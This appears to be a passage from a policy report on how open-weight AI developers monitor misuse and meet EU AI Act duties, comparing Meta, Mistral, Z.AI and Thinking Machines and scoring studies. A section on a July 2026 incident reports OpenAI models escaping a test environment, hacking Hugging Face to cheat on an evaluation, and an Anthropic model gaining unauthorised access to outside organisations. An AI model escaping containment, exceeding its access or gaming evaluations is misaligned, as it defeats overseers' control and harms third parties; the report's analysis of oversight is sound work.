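*Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) considers how a regulator could track the use of open-weight image generators to create sexual abuse imagery. Platforms record download counts and the parent models that users declare, and some users upload sample images. Researchers have also mapped the hosting and payment services behind websites that "undress" people in photographs. But users supply much of this information and can easily falsify it, and a regulator can no longer track a model once users move it to a private forum or messaging channel.

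Developers can ask people for contact details before they download a model. The developer then learns who obtained the weights from its own page, but not what they did with them or who got a copy from somebody else.

A watermark may show a developer that people are sharing abusive images made with its model, but the developer cannot see images that stay private. If police find a watermarked image on a seized computer, the watermark identifies the model that produced it and, with other evidence, may help show whether the suspect made the image or downloaded it. Studies have reached different conclusions about whether fine-tuning a model removes its watermark.

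Companies that run open-weight models for customers are better placed than the developers to observe misuse, but some of them, such as Venice.ai, sell access to uncensored models. According to 10a Labs, Venice commissioned a version of a Mistral model that reportedly refuses only 2.2% of requests, and other people have published 73 repackaged copies of that version. Mistral can find the derivative and its copies on Hugging Face, but would have to rely on Venice to learn what Venice's customers ask the model to do. A company that advertises a lack of refusals may have little commercial reason to share that information.

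### Who discovered the known harms

Sexual abuse imagery is among the best-documented harms from open-weight models, and much of the evidence comes from outside the companies that developed them. Casper and colleagues cite academic researchers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, as reporting that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Mai and colleagues note that the charity also reported a 26,385% rise in the number of AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse between 2024 and 2025, to about 265 times as many. That figure does not measure how many of the videos came from open-weight models.

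Most image generators are probably outside the systemic-risk class, but they are a useful precedent because the harm became visible through images people shared. Someone who asks a language model for help with a pathogen, however, may produce nothing that anyone else sees.

For language models, outside researchers have mainly found tools rather than people harmed by them. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, 10a Labs identified 1,643 projects that use or recommend models without safeguards. It classed 411 of them as explicitly malicious, including programs for hacking, fraud and writing malware. One user had built two hacking tools on a derivative of Mistral's Mixtral model. A developer that found such a project would know that someone had adapted its model for crime, but not whether anyone had used the tool in an attack.

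The evidence on cyberattacks comes mostly from AI companies. Bengio and colleagues cite these companies' security analyses as showing that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in their operations. The companies can analyse traffic only on their own services, so the evidence probably overrepresents attacks involving hosted models. A shortage of known attacks with open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that criminals avoid them. Bengio and colleagues also note that systematic data on AI-assisted fraud, blackmail and intimate imagery remain limited, whatever kind of model the offender used.

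### The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Hosting a model does not guarantee that its developer can control it or that regulators will learn what they need to know. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face's production systems to cheat on the evaluation.

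OpenAI had set up the evaluation and was running the models itself, so it could reconstruct events far more easily than a developer could if its model had carried out the same intrusion while running on a stranger's computer. Hugging Face might then have noticed the intrusion but would have struggled to identify the model responsible.

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly and to the AI Office, according to Bastians and Herbosch in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered were insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. The request to Anthropic concerned a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

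OpenAI was less forthcoming about another incident, known as "RubyGems". A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. OpenAI may not have broken the law, because the Act does not make entirely clear how severe an incident must be to require a report.

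Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes another dispute, over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face intrusion reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. This legal uncertainty affects both hosted and open-weight developers, but the AI Office can demand a hosted provider's records, whereas a publisher of weights usually has no records of downloaded copies.

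### Estimating use that nobody sees

Public evidence can establish a minimum amount of misuse but not a maximum. If investigators linked 20 attacks in one year to an open-weight model, the actual number would be 40 at a detection rate of 50% and 2,000 at a rate of 1%. None of these studies estimates the detection rate, which probably varies widely between types of harm. Abusive images circulate and ransomware victims notice the attack, but an unsuccessful attempt to make a weapon may leave evidence only on the user's own computer.

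Trends are hard to interpret too. The number of published derivatives without safeguards rose sharply after Heretic appeared, but some of their makers may previously have removed safeguards privately. A falling count could mean that interest had declined, or that users had moved to platforms researchers do not search.

This limits what a developer can claim in its Model Report. A public derivative that answers dangerous questions is good evidence that a safeguard has failed in practice, and the developer can download it and measure its capabilities. But a lack of reported incidents does not show that the risk is still acceptable, especially for harms that leave few public traces.

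Computers that the police seize and servers that security companies recover after attacks would provide a better sample, because criminals did not choose to publish what is on them. If investigators routinely recorded which models they found and used ancestry tests on unfamiliar ones, developers could learn how often their models turn up in criminal cases. The sample would still include only criminals whose equipment investigators had found, and a model on a seized computer may have played no part in the crime.

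## What Meta, Mistral and Z.AI say they do

Meta, Mistral and Z.AI have all published the weights of large models, but they have disclosed very different amounts about how they manage the risks. Meta has had a detailed policy since 2025 and rewrote much of it in 2026. Z.AI has helped write guidance for open-weight developers in general. Mistral signed the Code but has published the least. In July 2026, a fourth developer, the American start-up Thinking Machines Lab, proposed its own way of releasing weights safely.

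### Which weights Meta publishes

Until 2026, Meta published the weights of its main language models. It has since become more selective.

| Model | Date | Weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Published |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Kept by Meta |
| Muse Glimmer, a family for laptops | August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | Published |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Kept by Meta |

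Shortly before Muse Spark came out, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited sources who said that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually. They said Meta first wanted to make sure that the models added no new level of safety risk, and to keep some pieces proprietary. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that Meta would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, and Meta did so two months later under the name Muse Spark Open. It is keeping the more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary. Alexandr Wang, who oversees Meta's models, cited security and performance as reasons (Kitson, 2026).

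Meta therefore keeps control of its most capable model and publishes a somewhat weaker one. The published model is still large, with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Seven companies offer it through their own servers, and it also runs on two linked Apple desktop computers.

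### How Meta's policy on risk changed

Meta (2025) wrote its first policy, the Frontier AI Framework, in line with voluntary international commitments it signed in May 2024. Version 1.1 sorts models into three levels. Meta would stop developing a "critical" model, one that would uniquely enable a scenario that could lead to catastrophe. It would not release a "high" model, one that would significantly help with such a scenario. It could release a "moderate" model.

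Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced this policy on 7 April 2026. Version 2 changed the instruction for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations". The practical difference for high-risk models is smaller than the wording suggests. Under version 1.1, Meta already had to reduce a high-risk model to the moderate level, after which it could presumably release the model. Version 2 makes that route explicit and requires Meta to validate the mitigations before release.

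Version 2 also makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous. Under version 1.1, a model reached the critical level only if a threat scenario would not occur without that model. If two companies published equally dangerous models, neither would have met this test, because an attacker could use the other one. Under version 2, it is generally enough that a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, meaning that it is a material factor, so two equally capable models can both meet the test.

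A change to the definition of a catastrophic outcome matters even more for open weights. Both versions cover only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not already bring about with existing tools. In version 1.1, existing tools could include other companies' AI models, so each new release might have raised the baseline for the next. Version 2 compares outcomes with what people could do without general-purpose AI. That baseline does not rise when a competitor publishes a stronger model, so a series of small increases can no longer push an outcome out of scope.

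Meta only partly removed the moving baseline. It may still measure a model's effect with uplift studies, which compare people who have the model with a control group. In both versions, the control group has access to existing AI models. As those models improve, the control group does better, so the new model appears to add less.

Meta also became less committed to open release. In version 1.1 of its policy, it wrote that it intended to continue releasing models openly. Version 2 omits this statement. It still describes sharing weights as a benefit, but only where doing so is consistent with the policy's processes.

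### What Meta must do before publishing weights

Version 2 is much more specific than version 1.1 about attackers who have the weights. Meta tests the safeguards of a hosted model against people who can only send prompts. If the model is released openly, or the hosted service allows fine-tuning, Meta also considers attackers who can train the model further. It commits to training such a model in the dangerous fields itself, to estimate how capable anyone could make it. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, and the Code's testing rules call for much the same.

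In cybersecurity, Meta starts with simple hacking puzzles and gives the model ten attempts at each. If the model solves fewer than 75% in every category, Meta rates it moderate or lower. Otherwise Meta provisionally rates it high and does not deploy it before running harder tests, such as breaking into a simulated company network without setting off alarms. Before an open release, Meta has to repeat the assessment with fine-tuned versions of the model.

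The policy is weaker on what should happen if an open-weight model fails. For cybersecurity, Meta lists filters on inputs and outputs, limits on the number of requests, monitoring for abuse, identity checks and logging. Anyone running their own copy of the model can leave all of these out. Meta also says it will consider giving defenders special access, which would normally mean not publishing the weights. These measures are therefore a reason to host a model that is dangerous at hacking rather than release its weights. Keeping Muse Wonder proprietary would be consistent with that, but Meta has not published enough to show that the policy led to the decision.

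For chemical and biological weapons, Meta relies mainly on refusals. In its example of an acceptable result, a model responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous questions on a test called BioTIER, and to 40% when the questioner uses typical attacks. Meta may raise these figures for a riskier deployment. If a hosted model met them, filters and account bans could add further protection. For published weights, the figures mean little unless the attacks include fine-tuning, which can remove nearly all of a model's refusals. Under the general rule about attackers who can train the model, Meta should include fine-tuning, but the numerical example does not mention it.

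Version 2 also doesn't mention filtering dangerous material out of the training data, the safeguard that has held up best in experiments on biology, though Meta may do it anyway. The policy describes how Meta tests an open-weight model in far more detail than how it would make a dangerous one safe to publish.

Meta's policy differs from the EU rules in two ways that could matter if Meta uses the policy to show that it complies with the Act. The risk tiers that the Code requires include tiers for harmful manipulation and for radiological and nuclear weapons. Meta has no tier for manipulation, although its cybersecurity section covers large-scale fraud, and it treats radiological and nuclear weapons as subjects for further research.

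The second difference is which models the policy covers. Meta's computing threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so a model with 42 billion active parameters would pass the EU threshold after about 40 trillion tokens and Meta's after about 400 trillion. The policy can also cover a model below Meta's threshold if Meta expects it to be unusually capable in a dangerous field.

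### The release of Muse Spark Open

Meta's first safety assessment of Muse Spark was not enough to decide whether to publish the weights. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* concludes that the remaining risk was acceptable for deployment within Meta AI, the company's own assistant. Meta recognises in Version 2 that open release is different, and gives a change from closed to open release as an example of when it would update such a report.

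When Meta published the weights in October, it said it had given the model additional safety training because open weights raise their own concerns. It also said the model met the thresholds for release under a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", which may be a successor to version 2 or a new name for it. Meta put detailed results in the model card but released the weights before the full evaluation report, which it promised "soon".

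Version 2 allows this order because it requires Meta to update a report "promptly" but does not say that it must do so before release. The Code would have required a Signatory to finish the new assessment before releasing the model. Meta has not signed the Code, and it may have finished its assessment internally before October. But outsiders could not use the full report to object to the release until after people had downloaded the model.

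Meta and its partners also made the model easy to modify. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) advertises support for supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two ways to train the model further. The ability to do this is one of the main attractions of an open-weight model, and most people will use it for ordinary purposes. But the same software could help someone remove the additional safety training, so testing the unmodified model provides little evidence of how long that training would last.

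### What Meta says about monitoring and incidents

In version 1.1, Meta listed better "post-release monitoring of open source AI models" among the subjects it still had to research. In version 2, Meta changed this to "post-deployment monitoring of models". Tse and colleagues cite version 2 as a developer's acknowledgement that monitoring methods for open-weight models are underdeveloped. Version 1.1 supports that claim better, because in version 2 Meta acknowledges only that monitoring in general needs work.

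Meta's firmest promise is to watch for malicious hacking and breaches of its safeguards "across our products", where it can see what happens. It also promises to keep checking after deployment whether its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse work, but it doesn't explain how it would do this for copies on other people's computers. Version 2 does not mention searching public repositories for derivatives or asking hosting companies for information, both of which Meta could do without seeing anyone's prompts.

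Version 2 of Meta's framework improves on version 1.1 by adding a section on incidents. It describes a global programme that identifies incidents from internal and external sources and reports critical ones "as appropriate". But it does not define a critical incident, name the authority that would receive the reports or set a deadline for them.

In the hospital attack example, Meta would have to update its preparedness report if it considered the attack a major incident. The policy has no rule on whether Meta should inform the AI Office, or on whether an attack using someone else's derivative of Meta's model counts as an incident involving that model. Article 55 applies to Meta regardless, so if the model has systemic risk, Meta needs a more detailed procedure than the one it has published.

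### Mistral's public record

Mistral promised to publish a policy on severe risks, but the non-profit SaferAI listed it among the companies that had not done so. Mistral still does not appear to have published a Framework or a summary of a Model Report.

Mistral may well have written both documents, and its silence is not evidence of a breach. A Signatory with a model in the systemic-risk class has to give these documents to the AI Office, but does not always have to make them public. The text by Samwald and colleagues requires Signatories to publish summaries only if and as far as this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. They need not publish a summary of a Model Report if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model.

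It is also unclear which of Mistral's models count as having systemic risk. The guide for open-source developers lists Mistral Large 2 as meeting the computing threshold, but neither Mistral nor the Commission appears to have said publicly whether it classifies any of the company's open-weight models that way. Mistral could have asked the Commission to exempt a model above the threshold without the public knowing. In any case, Mistral has until August 2027 to make Mistral Large 2 comply, because the model came out in 2024.

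Mistral also does not seem to have explained how it monitors downloaded copies or finds serious incidents. Secrecy is harder to justify here, because attackers would learn almost nothing useful if Mistral said whether it looks for derivatives, such as the uncensored one made for Venice.ai, and whether it contacts the people who host them. That information would let outsiders judge whether the only prominent European publisher of large models has found a workable way to monitor them.

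### The framework by Concordia AI and Z.AI

Tse and colleagues address the problem of lost control more directly than Meta does. They searched a general framework for managing AI risks, which Concordia AI had written with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, for protocols that work only if the developer controls how people use the model. They then suggested replacements, the main ones of which are in the table.

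| What a hosted developer can do | What an open-weight developer should do instead |
| --- | --- |
| Assess the model as customers will use it, with its safeguards on | Assess what a well-resourced attacker could get from it by fine-tuning |
| Check who its customers are | Rely on repositories and hosting companies to check users |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Filter the training data, and offer filters to those willing to install them |
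| Watch how people use the model | Follow public derivatives and learn from abuse of similar hosted models |
| Withdraw a release that goes wrong | Release in stages, then depend on defences elsewhere |

The replacements are good advice, but several of them rely on someone other than the developer to carry them out. A repository can check who downloads a file, while a company that sells uncensored models has little reason to do so. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that indirect monitoring does not close the gap in what a developer can see, and they leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a model for harmful purposes.

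They also explain why a model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability if its developer plans to publish the weights. They base this on four factors: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could withstand the harm. Publishing the weights increases the risk from the first two, since anyone can then use the model anywhere. A skilled team can also remove the safeguards and publish the altered model for people who couldn't have removed them themselves. The developer therefore has to plan for the strongest likely attacker, even if nearly all users are amateurs.

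Suppose a hosted model becomes too dangerous at a score of 70 on some test, and a skilled team could add 10 points to an open-weight model by fine-tuning it. An open-weight model released with a score of 60 would then already be at the limit. If the developer fine-tunes the model itself and measures a score of 70, that score includes the 10 points, so the developer should not subtract them again. But it would still need a margin for the larger number of possible attackers and the lack of monitoring. Tse and colleagues don't say how large that margin should be, so two developers could both follow their advice and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

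The fourth factor, society's resilience, can instead reduce the risk of publishing. If hospitals patch their software faster or DNA suppliers screen their orders better, a model that was too dangerous last year may become acceptable. Publishing weights can itself help defenders. Considering resilience is reasonable in principle, but the framework gives no way to measure it, and a developer eager to publish could easily overestimate it.

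The assessment places each model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** the risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as releasing the model in stages, giving access to vetted researchers or hosting it while considering whether to publish.
- **Red:** the model has crossed a line set for its field, such as biological weapons, and the developer suspends the release.

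The green zone is demanding because it also covers versions of a model that other people might make, so refusal training alone could not put a dangerous model there. The yellow zone is less clear because Tse and colleagues do not state as a rule that a yellow model should become green before its developer publishes the weights without restrictions. It should, since staged release is a safety measure only while the stages last.

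If a published model turns out to belong in the red zone, they say mitigation has to shift to the wider ecosystem. That is realistic, but it is hard to reconcile with the Code, under which the provider remains responsible for keeping the risk acceptable.

The framework has two other weaknesses as a guide to the Code. First, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their analysis of how open release increases risk, because they see no substantial evidence that open release increases that particular risk. The Code requires Signatories to assess it for every model in the class. Even if open release does not make a model more likely to escape control, it makes the model harder to shut down afterwards. Second, Tse and colleagues mention shared early warnings and emergency plans for incidents but set no deadlines.

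The framework does not bind Z.AI either. Three of its eight contributors work at Z.AI and the other five at Concordia AI. It sets out what developers should do, but Z.AI does not promise in it to apply the zones to its own models. It is better evidence of what some Z.AI staff consider good practice than of what the company does.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI's release of GLM-5.3 in August 2026 is the framework's main example of good practice. Z.AI cited the risk that people could use the model for harm as well as good, and first let vetted security partners evaluate it in controlled settings. It then widened access and offered the model through its own servers. It published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and preparing for the release.

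This is close to the staged access suggested in Measure 5.1 of the Code. It shows that a company whose business includes publishing weights can delay their release, at least for a while.

Tse and colleagues' only source for this account is a statement Z.AI posted on X. They do not name the partners or say how long each stage lasted, what the evaluations found, whether Z.AI changed the model as a result, or which zone GLM-5.3 belonged to. A developer could go through the same stages with a fixed publication date and ignore everything it learned. To show that the stages affected its decision, Z.AI would have to say what result would have stopped it from publishing the weights.

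### Thinking Machines' proposal

Thinking Machines, founded by the former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, published the weights of its first model, Inkling, on 15 July 2026 (Ghaffary, 2026). On 31 July it explained its approach in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. The company said it would start with limited access to a hosted model, then open the service to the public while monitoring it, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported that. At each stage it would choose the most open option that the evidence allowed.

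The proposal adds a useful stage that the account of GLM-5.3 lacks, in which a developer could let customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers before publishing the weights, as Thinking Machines does with its Tinker service. The developer can then cut off customers it sees trying to remove safeguards. Cautious attackers will probably wait for the weights, so the trial would still underestimate deliberate misuse.

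Thinking Machines released Inkling as an open-weight model from the start. Before launch, it ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous knowledge and hacking skills, and Apollo Research for behaviour such as scheming and sabotage. The company also trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests, because it does not consider refusals a durable safeguard once weights are public. It says these versions gave no new help with weapons or cyberattacks and performed about as well as other open-weight models.

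Thinking Machines concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It recognises that this is "important but not sufficient", and it also considered whether Inkling would make dangerous abilities easier to use. But it based its decision mainly on marginal risk, which would not be enough for a Signatory under Measure 4.2.

The EU rules may well apply to Thinking Machines, because its model Inkling is probably large enough for the systemic-risk class. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, reports that the model has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which implies about 1.1 × 10^25 operations, just above the Act's threshold. The estimate is rough, and Thinking Machines could ask for an exemption. If the request failed, the Act's duties would apply to Inkling on the EU market without the delay for older models.

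The proposal offers little for the period after the weights are published. All the monitoring it describes takes place while the company hosts the model, and it has no procedure for serious incidents. Thinking Machines calls it a high-level framework and has promised a more detailed one that will include the conditions under which the company would stop a release.

### The four developers compared

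The table compares what the developers have said publicly about each duty.

| Duty | Meta (version 2) | Mistral | Z.AI (framework with Concordia AI) | Thinking Machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing before publishing weights | Will fine-tune the model in dangerous fields | Nothing public found | Recommends worst-case fine-tuning | Tested Inkling with refusals removed |
| Mitigation | Mainly refusals and controls on hosted models | Nothing public found | Recommends filtering data and staged release | Plans staged release; still researching data filtering |
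| Decision to publish | Risk must be moderate or lower after mitigation | Nothing public found | Green zone, with lower thresholds than for hosted models | Most open option that the evidence supports |
| Monitoring downloaded copies | No specific method | Nothing public found | Recommends indirect signals | No method |
| Serious incidents | Will report critical ones "as appropriate" | Nothing public found | Recommends shared response mechanisms | No procedure |

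Meta, Mistral and Z.AI have said most about the period before release, when they still hold the only copies of the weights. This emphasis is sensible, because that is when an open-weight developer can do the most. But none of them has published a full procedure for its duties after release, even though several parts of one would not require hosting the model. A developer could publish an address for incident reports, a schedule for searching repositories and a rule for deciding when misuse of a derivative counts as an incident involving its own model.

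### Checking the developers' accounts

Outsiders can check some claims about an open-weight model better than the same claims about a hosted one. If Meta says that Muse Spark Open has strong safeguards, researchers can download the model, test its refusals and try to remove the safeguards. Meta cannot change the copy they have downloaded.

Such checks matter because a developer's test results may come from a different version of the model than the one it released. According to Fortune (2026), Meta used specialised, unreleased versions of Llama 4 to get better scores on some benchmarks, and the released version did not perform as well. Those benchmarks tested ability rather than safety, but a developer could make the same substitution in a safety test, deliberately or by mistake.

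People who download a model cannot see how its developer decided to publish it. Under version 2, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk assign a model's risk level, and either of them can approve its deployment. The public cannot tell whether they have ever refused approval. Thinking Machines named its outside testers, which makes its account more credible, but it summarised their findings itself. Willison found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American AI companies, and its training data documentation nearly empty.

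Checking what happens after release is even harder. A developer that reports no serious incidents may have searched carefully and found none, or it may not have searched. One could tell which from records of when it searched, which derivatives it tested, what warnings it received and what it did about them. The AI Office can demand such records from any provider of a model classed as posing systemic risk, including one that has not signed the Code.

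## Studies that score developers' frameworks

Two non-profits have scored developers on what they publish about severe risks. SaferAI rated only their Frameworks, while the Future of Life Institute graded a much wider range of evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leading models are hosted, take the top two places in both rankings, and Meta comes fourth. Neither study tested whether developers comply with the Code.

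### How SaferAI scored the Frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the Frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 to publish such a policy and had then done so. It therefore has no scores for four of the best-known publishers of weights: Mistral and Z.AI (listed under its former name, Zhipu AI), which had promised but not published, and Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had done neither.

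The researchers used 65 criteria in four groups, each of which counts for a quarter of the total:

- **Risk identification:** which risks the company looks for, and how it works out what could go wrong.
- **Risk analysis and evaluation:** how much risk it accepts, and what measurements would show that a model had reached the limit.
- **Risk treatment:** security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
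- **Risk governance:** who makes the decisions and who checks them.

SaferAI gave each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A company got 0% if its Framework did not mention the subject, and less for "we may consider" than for "we will". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked that the scoring was consistent across companies. SaferAI published its reasons for all 780 scores, with quotations from the Frameworks.

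Stelling and colleagues ignored model cards and research papers. They reasoned that a Framework is a lasting commitment, whereas a model card may describe something a company did only once. Reading Frameworks alone also avoids favouring companies that publish a lot. But a company gets no credit for thorough tests it describes only in a model card.

The criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, rather than from the Code. Stelling and colleagues note that they resemble parts of the Code, but the two sometimes differ. One criterion requires a limit on risk expressed as probability multiplied by severity, and all 12 companies scored 0% on it. The Code requires only tiers of measurable capability, so a company could comply with it on this point and still score 0%. The criteria also don't cover how many days a company would take to report a death or a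 cyberattack, so a company with full marks could miss the Code's deadlines.

### The scores

Meta, NVIDIA and the Canadian company Cohere all publish weights. The table compares them with three companies whose leading models are hosted.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
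| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all 12 | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

All 12 companies scored low. A company that adopted the best of their commitments on each criterion would still score only 54%. Stelling and colleagues call their standard aspirational and say the low scores may be natural in such a young field.

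Meta did best on the first two groups. It got the highest score of all 12 companies for modelling how harm could happen, because it published threat scenarios and described how it works with experts to develop them. It did badly on governance, with 0% for an executive risk officer, internal audit and board oversight.

G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, came third with 24%. SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's Framework. G42 therefore had help from people who knew what SaferAI considers good practice, though that doesn't make the score wrong.

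### Scores on mitigation, monitoring and incidents

The overall scores cover many duties besides those that matter most for open-weight models, so the next table shows five of the more relevant parts.

| What SaferAI scored | Meta | NVIDIA | Cohere | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing a model as hard as a likely attacker would | 50% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 90% | 50% |
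| Safeguards against misuse | 25% | 19% | 15% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Checking that mitigations still work | 20% | 10% | 13% | 43% | 43% | 23% |
| Looking for new risks after release | 63% | 5% | 25% | 5% | 10% | 10% |
| Procedures for incidents | 10% | 75% | 0% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

None of the 65 criteria mentions open-weight models. The closest is the criterion on testing, which suggests fine-tuning the model or using a helpful-only version in case attackers obtain the weights. Anyone can obtain published weights, so this testing matters more for NVIDIA and Cohere, which publish theirs, than for Anthropic. But NVIDIA and Cohere both scored 0% on the criterion.

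SaferAI's examples of safeguards against misuse include refusal training, filters, monitoring of use and checks on customers. Meta scored 25% on these safeguards because it listed measures without specifying which it would use at each level of risk. It also promised to reduce risk to "moderate levels" without defining the term. Stelling and colleagues add that Meta committed to stress-testing its safeguards only for models "not being considered for external release". If they read the policy correctly, the commitment did not cover the models that outsiders could modify.

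These criticisms are partly out of date because Meta has since replaced the policy they concern. Version 2 requires fine-tuning tests before an open release, and its numerical example for refusals is the kind of measurable target SaferAI wanted. No company scored above 10% for such targets in the study, so Meta would probably score higher on safeguards now.

Meta's 63% for finding new risks after release is the highest of the 12. Stelling and colleagues cite its "more detailed commitments to post-deployment monitoring" as one reason it finished ahead of Google DeepMind. But Meta earned most of the credit for a plan to hold regular threat-modelling exercises and workshops, and to assess new kinds of risk that these uncovered. Such workshops are useful, and a developer can hold them whether or not it hosts the model. Meta would not learn from them what people were doing with downloaded copies,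 so the high score does not mean that it has found a way to monitor those copies.

Meta scored lower on checking whether its mitigations still work. It got 50% for saying it would observe models in use and update its policy accordingly, but 0% for letting outsiders review or repeat the checks. Meta and Google DeepMind both scored 24% overall on continued testing and monitoring.

Only one criterion is mainly about incidents, and it counts for about 1.6% of the total score. NVIDIA scored highest on it because it promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans, while Meta scored 10%. The criterion covers what a company would do to limit harm and whom it would inform, but not how it would discover an incident involving someone else's copy of its model. The ranking is therefore very weak evidence of whether a company could fulfil Commitment 9.

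### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes the developers that publish weights and that SaferAI left out. The summer 2026 edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered company documents, news reports, test results and survey responses up to 3 June. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew best.

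The reviewers decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converted their grades to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them first across reviewers and then across domains. The table shows the overall scores and the four domains closest to the Code's duties. It omits the domains of governance and plans for existential safety, and also omits xAI, which scored 0.65.

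| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Information sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- | D+ |
| Z.AI | 0.88 | F | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | F | D- | C- | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | D- |
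| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The five companies best known for publishing weights all scored below the three leading hosted developers. Four of them, Z.AI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, had published no Framework, and their grades for safety frameworks mostly reflect that. Z.AI and Alibaba got slightly more credit because they have dedicated safety teams. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 and the guidance it wrote with Concordia AI came too late to count.

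The Institute gave its reviewers the relevant parts of the Code as background, along with new laws from California, New York and Illinois. It told them that this material was not a marking scheme, so an F doesn't mean a company has broken the Code. Signing the Code is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Meta got a better grade than Mistral in that domain, although Mistral had signed the Code and Meta had not.

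The Institute made an allowance for Chinese companies by explaining to the reviewers that these companies often follow state rules and official standards instead of making voluntary promises, and by summarising the Chinese rules for each domain. It describes no similar allowance for open-weight models in its account of its method. One indicator covers whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably once a model's weights are public. The reviewers decided for themselves how much each indicator counted, so it is impossible to work out how much this one affected any grade.

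Another indicator covers how companies report serious incidents to governments, including their public commitments and past conduct. The Institute credits Z.AI with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" and gives DeepSeek and Mistral less credit. But the grade for information sharing also covers matters such as publishing system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot) and lobbying on AI laws, so readers can't infer from Z.AI's D how well it would handle an incident.

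### What the low grades are based on

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company does little or only discloses little. Mistral, for example, did not answer the survey and has not published a Framework, so it would have got poor grades even with excellent internal procedures. If one of Mistral's models is in the systemic-risk class, the AI Office may receive documents that the reviewers never saw.

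However, silence does not explain all of Mistral's grades. The current harms domain includes tests of the models themselves, for example of how well they refuse harmful requests. The Institute reports that Mistral and DeepSeek did much worse on these tests than the other companies. The results are direct evidence about the safeguards in an unmodified model, but not about how long those safeguards would last once someone fine-tuned it.

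Meta's D- for current harms has little to do with publishing weights. One reviewer cited incidents involving sexual companion chatbots and a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The EU could reasonably worry about both, but they are poor evidence of whether Meta can manage the risks of a downloaded model. The domain also covers military use of AI, which has little bearing on the duties discussed here.

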